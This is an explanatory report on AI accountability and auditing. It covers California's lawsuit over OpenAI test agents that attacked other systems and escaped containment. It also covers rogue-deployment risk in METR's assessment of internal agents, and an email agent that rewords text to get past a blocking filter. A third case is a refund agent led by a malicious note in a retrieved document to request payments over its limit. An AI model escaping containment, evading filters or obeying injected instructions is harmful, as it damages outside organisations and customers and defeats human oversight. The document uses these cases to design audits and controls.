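California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack concerns tests rather than a product that customers were using. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its work and by letting agents access other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance, which in California law means something harmful to a community or a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim.

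Attorney General Rob Bonta's office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI has described the attack as evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Both descriptions could be true, because a person can be responsible for the conditions in which an agent acts without having directed the action. DeBardeleben reaches much the same view of the incident. OpenAI had told the agents to attempt advanced attacks, had reduced their tendency to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed.

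The state claims that the attack was one of "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK explains that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI itself had reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state uses a company's own reports against it, other companies may be tempted to record less. That risk is a reason to make such reports mandatory rather than to ignore them in court.

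In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri says the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also points to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. If other companies took the same risks, that might help show what care was usual in the industry, but not that this care was enough. It also does not answer the separate allegation that OpenAI misled the public.

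The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, would owe $400,000 in total, though a court could count violations differently. A $400,000 penalty would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. An order to change its testing could do much more than the penalties to prevent another attack.

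Other lawsuits against OpenAI concern products that people use. At least eight states had already sued over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous advice, according to the Associated Press. Florida's suit also names the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office announcement *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a school shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). That claim is more about duty than cause, because failing to report something implies an obligation to report it. These allegations are also unproven.

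### Owners, powers and duties for the email agent

The integrator could have prevented the leak most easily. The employee should explain what happened, but it would be unfair to discipline them for not reading closely when the office had set the pace.

It is better to divide duties before a harm than to argue about them afterwards. Each duty needs a named owner with enough power to carry it out, or that person may be blamed for harms they couldn't prevent. The log also has to record who passed each task to whom, or nobody can tell whether an owner did their part. The office and its suppliers could write the following division into their contracts and revise it whenever the system changes.

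| Stage | Owner | Power | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The office's privacy officer | Can forbid a use of the agent | Writes down what emails may contain and who may receive them |
| Training | The developer's head of training | Can change the training and delay a release | Looks for habits such as rewording blocked text, and tells integrators about any that remain |
| Testing | The integrator's head of testing | Can stop the product's release | Tests the whole agent against the office's rules, including private data in unusual forms |
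| Integration | The integrator's product manager | Can change the prompt, filter, template and connectors | Runs the filter last, shows approvers any earlier block, and repairs faults by an agreed deadline |
| Operation | The office's customer service manager | Can suspend the agent, narrow its permissions and limit each employee's workload | Gives employees time to read drafts, acts on complaints and makes sure that affected customers hear about a leak |
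| Update | The integrator's product manager | Can delay or reverse changes to the product | Warns the office before a change and explains what could behave differently |
| Retirement | The office's IT manager | Can close the agent's accounts and erase its memory | Removes all access, keeps the records that open complaints need, and deletes the rest on schedule |

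## Renewing the audit and reassigning duties when the system or its use changes

The audit of the email agent covered what it sent in March, and later changes don't affect those findings. But the office mostly wants the audit as evidence that the agent will keep following the rules, and that holds only while the agent and its use stay roughly the same. An audit expires for that purpose when there is a material change, meaning one large enough that people can no longer rely on the earlier evidence without a fresh check.

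A material change can undermine a system's approval while everything still seems to work. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, gives examples including new users, a different cloud service and wider authority. The office's audit could also become outdated without any change to the agent, for example if the office starts serving customers in another country.

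### What each piece of evidence depends on

Most changes affect only some of the evidence. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a register that lists, for each piece of evidence, the claim it supports, the exact configuration tested, an owner, a review date and the parts of the system it depends on. The owner grades each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. When something changes, the size of the change and the grade of the dependency determine what happens to the evidence.

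| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. In a retest, someone reruns the test by a deadline. Until then, the evidence can support what the agent already does, but not new permissions. Invalid evidence no longer supports the claim.

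For example, the timed drill for suspending the agent depends critically on the office's staff and only peripherally on the model. Replacing all the managers would invalidate the drill, while a major model upgrade would call for a quick review of it. The same upgrade would invalidate the developer's refusal score, which depends critically on the model and not at all on the managers. If nobody has listed a record's dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest.

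Srivastava, an independent researcher, says nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions. It is probably weakest at judging the size of a change, since removing the word "not" from a prompt is a tiny edit that could have a large effect. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). The office should therefore grade a change by the worst effect it could have on a criterion, however few lines it alters.

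### Six kinds of change

| What changes | Example | Evidence that survives | Evidence to gather again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer releases a new version | Tests of software outside the model, such as the address check | The rate of content failures, behaviour after a block, and how well monitors catch the new model's mistakes |
| Scaffolding | The integrator rewrites the prompt | Tests of the database permissions | Emails from the whole agent, and tests of any part that receives something different |
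| Tools and permissions | The agent gains access to a shared calendar | Tests of older limits that the new tool cannot bypass | The limits on the new tool, and the sequences of actions it makes possible |
| Users | A new team starts using the agent | Tests of the software checks | Violation rates for the team's tasks, and how many planted errors its members catch |
| Purpose | The agent moves from sales to debt collection | Facts about how the software works | The criteria, then most of the evidence that emails meet them |
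| Institution | The office halves the team that approves emails | Tests of the agent's unapproved drafts | Approvals, complaints and the suspension drill |

A new model can also make the monitoring worse. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an upgrade changes an agent's behaviour at once, while its monitors remain calibrated to the old model. A judge that caught 90% of the old model's violations may catch a much smaller share of the new one's, and the office would see fewer flags and might think the agent had improved. The auditor should plant violations typical of the new model and measure how many the judge catches.

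Employees' knowledge of the agent can go out of date too. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) discuss what happens when people cannot tell why the same input now produces a different output. An employee who has learned that the agent gets refunds right but confuses customers with the same surname may check only the names. If the new version is better with names and worse with refunds, this habit will let more errors through, even if the agent makes fewer errors overall. The auditor therefore has to test the approvals again after an upgrade, even though the employees are the same.

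All of these comparisons require a record of what was normal before the change. Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond the Questionnaire*, treats a system's first weeks of live use as a separate phase for making this record. In his example, a government department that uses AI to sort letters records what kinds of letters arrive, how accurately the system routes them and how long they take to reach the right person. The department then sets limits for each measure before the project team hands the system over. He based the proposal on policy documents and discussions with officials, and has not yet evaluated it in use.

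The office should make a new baseline after each material change but also keep the original. Otherwise a gradual decline could go unnoticed. If each version of the agent passes as long as its violation rate is at most 0.2 percentage points higher than the last version's, five upgrades could raise the rate from 0.5% to 1.5%.

### Assumptions with indicators and owners

Listing the assumptions behind an audit verdict makes it much easier to tell when the verdict no longer holds. Some industries already do this with safety cases. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires companies to monitor indicators of whether the safety case is still valid and to act when an indicator passes its limit. For the email agent, the list might begin like this:

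| Assumption | Indicator | Owner | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is the one the auditor tested | Version number, and weekly replies to the same old emails | Integrator's product manager | Employees approve every email until a new sample passes |
| Employees read drafts before approving them | Share of planted errors they catch, with a minimum of 80% | Customer service manager | Each employee gets fewer drafts |
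| The outside service receives only postcodes | The connector's log | Integrator's product manager | The integrator closes the connection |
| Complaints reach someone who can act | Time taken to answer a test complaint | Customer service manager | The manager suspends unapproved sending |
| The criteria still match the law and the agent's purpose | A quarterly check of new laws and new uses | Privacy officer | The office revises the criteria and retests |

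Indicators can fail too. A month without complaints might mean that customers are happy or that the complaints address has stopped working. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, propose a second set of indicators to check whether the first performs as expected. The test complaint in the table is such a check on the complaints count.

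Some assumptions should expire early because developers are working on changes that would make them false. In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness it would need to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review* notes that developers want to improve situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth because these make products more useful. It recommends that a safety case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it, and that reviewers ask developers to justify how long the case is supposed to last.

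A list of assumptions can also save work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, suggests recording the evidence for each assumption and the level of confidence in it, to show which ones a new discovery is most likely to overturn. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) links monitors to particular assumptions so that engineers can rerun only the affected checks. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, finds that monitoring can similarly prompt a new safety evaluation in safety-critical fields.

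However, the list contains only the assumptions somebody thought of. An office that never imagined the agent spelling out an account number would have had no indicator for it. The auditor still needs to check randomly chosen emails for surprises.

### Four triggers for a new audit

| Trigger | A new audit starts when | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | A fixed period ends | A serious change soon after the last audit |
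| Change | Someone reports a change | Changes nobody reports, and small changes that matter only in combination |
| Measured drift | An indicator passes its limit | Rare failures, and anything without an indicator |
| Incident | Someone confirms a harm or a near miss | Harm that nobody notices, and always the first harm |

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* criticises relying only on a fixed schedule, because updates come too late when conditions change quickly and waste effort when they do not. But a fixed schedule prompts a review even if nobody has noticed a change. Srivastava suggests that permission to operate should last at most 90 days where the potential consequences are serious and the controls or evidence are weak, and up to a year in the least worrying cases. He offers these periods as illustrations and has no data to support them.

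Checking the system after every change depends on people reporting changes, and model suppliers may not. Statistical tests for drift can detect some unreported changes, but they need data, and a permission the agent has never used produces none. Srivastava would treat a lack of data from an unmonitored part of the system as an unresolved question, never as evidence of safety. Incidents provide the clearest evidence, but they tend to draw attention to one failure. For example, an office that has just had a leak may spend a month working on its filter and overlook its approvals.

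The office should start a check as soon as any of the four triggers applies. It also needs a rule for small changes that add up. Suppose that in January the agent gets permission to read suppliers' invoices so that it can answer questions about them. In March it gets permission to correct mistakes in supplier records, and in June to send routine emails to suppliers without approval. Each request seems sensible and takes a few minutes to grant. By June the agent can affect payments, although nobody decided to give it that role. A forged email saying that a supplier has changed banks could lead the agent to alter the supplier's bank details and confirm the change, and the office's next payment would go to the forger.

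The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of permissions. An agent with n permissions has

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

pairs of permissions. Going from four permissions to twelve raises the number of pairs from 6 to 66, and longer sequences increase faster still. A reviewer who considers each new permission separately looks at eight requests and none of the 60 new pairs.

Srivastava's method does not cover accumulated patches, and he leaves each organisation to set its own limit. Carlucci and colleagues explain that simply counting patches may understate the problem, because safeguards meant to back each other up can weaken together. The same pressure to save time can lead a company to grant exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything and keep the same number of reviewers while the work grows. Their analysis shows how this could happen but not how often it does.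 They suggest that auditors track the number and age of exceptions, the delay between an alert and an intervention, and the amount of agent-written work compared with the reviewers' capacity.

The office can compare each request with the configuration at the last audit instead of last week's. It could require a new audit after five added permissions, or sooner if the agent could then both read messages from strangers and change records that affect payments. Permissions could also lapse after 90 days unless someone asks to keep them, which would remove the ones nobody uses.

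### Assessing a whole company at intervals

Checks tied to a model's release miss changes inside the developer, which may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or reduce its monitoring without releasing anything. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an example of assessing companies periodically instead. METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI.

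In the assessment, METR examined whether agents that the companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. Readers could therefore tell roughly how soon the conclusion might be out of date.

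The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they could leave the project without public notice until they approved the use of their non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Silent exits would matter more in a repeated assessment, because a company could withdraw unnoticed in bad years. Publishing the list of participants at the start of each round would make such withdrawals visible. METR also allowed companies to redact or anonymise their information, and mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

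A periodic assessment can miss what happens between rounds, so it works best alongside checks on major changes. Both would suit an office with several agents. The email agent and an invoicing agent might each pass an audit when the office buys them, and later start sharing a database in which one agent's notes affect what the other does. A yearly audit of everything the office runs would be more likely to find this connection than separate audits of each product.

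### Introducing a system in stages

The office can limit the harm from a wrong assumption by introducing the agent gradually. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for doing this. They argue that nobody can fully align an autonomous system with human values, partly because people disagree about values and partly because values change, so designers should ask when the remaining risk is acceptable. For the risk to be acceptable, they argue, the possible harm must have credible limits, someone must be able to justify the risk publicly (including who bears it), and people must be able to revise the judgement later. They illustrate the need for revision with playground equipment that was judged safe and hasn't changed, but now gets hot enough to burn children because of climate change.

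They propose four stages in a framework written for robots, and they leave systems based on language models to future research. The right-hand column extends their work by applying the stages to the email agent.

| Stage | What happens | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| System alignment | Developers make the system robust, and make its appearance match what it can do | The integrator tests the agent in a mock office and tells employees what it does badly |
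| Context alignment | People who know the setting decide whether to allow the system, and under what conditions | The privacy officer, staff and customers' representatives agree on limits |
| Normative alignment | An organisation introduces the system gradually and phases out unwanted behaviour | One team uses the agent with approvals, then other teams join |
| Individual alignment | Private users adapt the system within the limits already set | Each employee can change the agent's style but not its permissions |

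A system that is unsuitable for its setting goes back to the first stage. The framework has no numerical tests for moving from one stage to the next, and van Lier and colleagues leave open who would enforce it. The office would have to choose an enforcer and set its own tests. For example, it could let a second team join only after 300 randomly chosen emails from the first team contain no content failures.

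Under the 2026 Singapore Consensus, people should be able to verify that a deployed agent's accumulated memory and actions still meet the standards it met before release. They should also be able to understand its plans, to pause, redirect or stop it, and to reverse what it has done. Developers build a way to restore the agent's memory to an earlier state, and deployers decide when to intervene. Whoever monitors the agent should not rely on the agent's own reports. The paper does not cover how to retire an agent safely.

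It also recommends relaxing approvals as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible, but a record earned under supervision partly reflects the supervisors' work. If employees corrected 30 of the agent's last 1,000 drafts, all 1,000 emails may have been fine when sent, but the agent alone would have sent 30 with mistakes. The office should count those corrected drafts as failures when deciding whether to remove approvals. Reliability at one task is also weak evidence of reliability at another, so a good record of drafting refund letters would not justify letting the agent pay refunds.

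### How the law moves duties after a change

The EU AI Act divides most duties between a system's "provider", who develops it and puts it on the market, and its "deployer", who uses it. For the email agent, the integrator is the provider and the office is the deployer. Most of the duties discussed here apply only to high-risk systems, so they probably don't apply to the email agent as the office uses it now.

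Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a system changed in this way counts as a new one and needs a new assessment.

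Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. So does a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but must still supply information and technical access unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

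Deployers have lighter duties than providers. Article 26 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, appoint competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If the system seems to present a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data about the system throughout its life, including data from deployers, to check that it still complies. Under these two articles, evidence of a change in use should reach the provider, which can correct the system.

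The duties have not begun. The 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed parts of the Act, and the duties for systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026). The same date applies to the other high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as sorting job applications. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. The 2024 text exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. An upgrade could therefore bring an older system under the law for the first time.

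These definitions are hard to apply to agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that adaptation the provider anticipated is not a substantial modification, but learning it did not foresee or test might be. Telling them apart requires a record of the memory and behaviour that the original assessment covered. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) also describes how a deployer might steer a model with prompts instead of retraining it, then claim it made no substantial modification, even if the effect is the same. An auditor interested in customers' safety should compare behaviour before and after the change, whether or not it legally counts as a substantial modification.

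American medical device law instead lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve some changes in advance. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Ferrario and Hatherley explain that the plan sets out the changes the manufacturer expects to make and the methods and controls it will use to keep the device safe and effective. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. Similarly, under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment.

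Advance approval is attractive because the two sides agree on the tests before anyone knows the results. It works only if the plan is fairly narrow, since a plan that allowed "improvements to the model" would permit almost anything. The office's contract could, for example, let the integrator install minor model updates if the new version passes a test on 500 emails and the old one can be restored within an hour, but require the office's consent for any new tool.

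### Three changes to the email agent

When the developer replaces the model with a newer version that scores better on the developer's own tests, the integrator runs both versions on the same emails, including private data in unusual forms, and checks whether the new model also rewords text after a block. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls the resulting claims marginal, because they concern only the difference between versions. The auditor also applies the office's fixed limit of 1%, measures the monitors again and plants errors for employees to catch. Employees approve every email until a random sample of 300 from live use contains no content failures. Earlier tests of the address check and the database permissions remain valid if nobody has changed that software.

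No one's legal role changes. The developer has to tell the integrator what it altered, and the customer service manager has to find time for the extra approvals.

The office wants to give the agent a payment tool for refunds of up to €50. Srivastava's example of a refund agent, which uses invented figures, shows what a test of good replies could miss. In 3 of 20 scenarios, a malicious note in a retrieved document led the agent to request a refund above its limit. A check on the payment server then blocked all 25 forced attempts to pay too much. With so few attempts, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the server's failure rate is 13.7%, above the 10% allowed in the example for a supervised pilot, so it remains unresolved whether the check is reliable enough for one. By the same method, the server would have to block about 370 attempts in a row to bring the upper end below 1%.

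The auditor tests the €50 limit on the payment server, where the model cannot alter it, and looks for ways around it, including combining the refund tool with the agent's older permissions. For example, the agent might send several €50 refunds to the same person, or edit a customer's bank details before sending a refund. The suspension drill needs a stricter time target because an agent could make many payments in an hour. Most of the evidence about ordinary emails still applies, but a small new sample is sensible because the tool's description changes the model's input.

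The finance manager becomes responsible for the refund limit and the daily total. If the integrator supplies the tool, it must retest the whole product. If the office connects the tool itself, it has done some of the integrator's work and should do the testing that goes with it. *Mind The Gap* (2026) similarly argues that a deployer who gives a model access to a live database and a way to act repeatedly has fundamentally changed the system. Paying small refunds would probably not make the agent high-risk under the EU Act, so the office should set out this testing duty in its contract.

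The office has also been using the agent to write sales emails, and now wants it to write to customers who owe money. The software is the same, but the recipients may be frightened, ill or unable to pay, and a message to the wrong address reveals that someone is in debt. The office has to write new criteria for tone, disputed debts, threats and signs that a customer is vulnerable, and should ask a debt advice charity to comment on them. The auditor then needs a new sample and baseline, and new tests of the employees who approve emails. The technical test results for the filter and the address check mostly still apply, but the low violation rate for sales emails is only weak evidence of how the agent will perform in debt collection.

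The collections manager takes over the duties of the manager who supervised the sales emails, and the privacy officer checks whether the office can lawfully use its sales records for this purpose. Whether the use is high-risk under the EU Act depends on what the agent does. Reminders about unpaid bills do not seem to be on the list of high-risk uses. If the agent also assesses which customers are likely to repay, and the office uses the result to decide who gets credit, that assessment would probably count as evaluating creditworthiness.

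In that case, the office's duties depend on the integrator's documents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports draft guidelines from the European Commission under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. If the integrator had excluded them, the office would probably become the provider by changing the purpose, and would have to arrange the conformity assessment itself. Otherwise, the integrator would probably already have the provider's duties. The office should find out whether it would become the provider before making the change, because few customer service departments are equipped to take on those duties for a high-risk system.

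According to *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, the model risk guidance that US bank regulators issued in April 2026 does not cover generative or agentic AI, and there is no supervisory template yet for controlling changes to such systems.

### The cost of re-auditing and the danger of routine approval

Repeating the whole audit after every change would be too much work. Suppose an audit takes 20 working days and the integrator makes 40 changes a year. Full audits would take 800 days, more than three people's full-time work. If 30 of the changes need only an hour's review, eight need a two-day retest and two need a full audit, the work takes about 60 days. These figures are invented, but a reduction of this size would explain why several of the proposals above match the check to the change.

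High testing costs can also make a system less safe, because an integrator may postpone a security repair to avoid a long test. The office can let the integrator install an urgent repair immediately and have employees approve every email until the tests are complete. The saving in the example depends on grading changes honestly, but the integrator has a reason to call a major change minor. The office's privacy officer, who does not pay for the tests, should therefore make the final decision on each grade.

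When reviews take little effort, the opposite risk is that people approve changes out of habit. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation alongside its code tends to check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging the code independently. This could happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time, and a note from an integrator such as "minor wording changes" could have the same effect. The privacy officer could look at the altered prompt first and write down which criteria it might affect before reading the note.

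The office can also test its reviewers by occasionally including a change that they should reject, such as a prompt that quietly removes the rule about new recipients. Srivastava suggests reserving part of the monitoring effort for random audits, which would sometimes catch a change that someone had wrongly graded as harmless. If the privacy officer has approved all 40 changes in a year, the integrator may simply be good at its job, but planting a bad change is an easy way to check whether the officer would reject one.

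The office has to decide what happens when someone misses the deadline for a check. Srivastava treats an expired authorisation as no authorisation. Under that rule, the email agent could go back to writing drafts for an employee to send. Customers would still get replies, and the extra work would give the manager a reason to complete the check. A hospital that relies on an AI system to sort urgent cases could not switch it off so easily, and would need staff who have practised doing the work without it.
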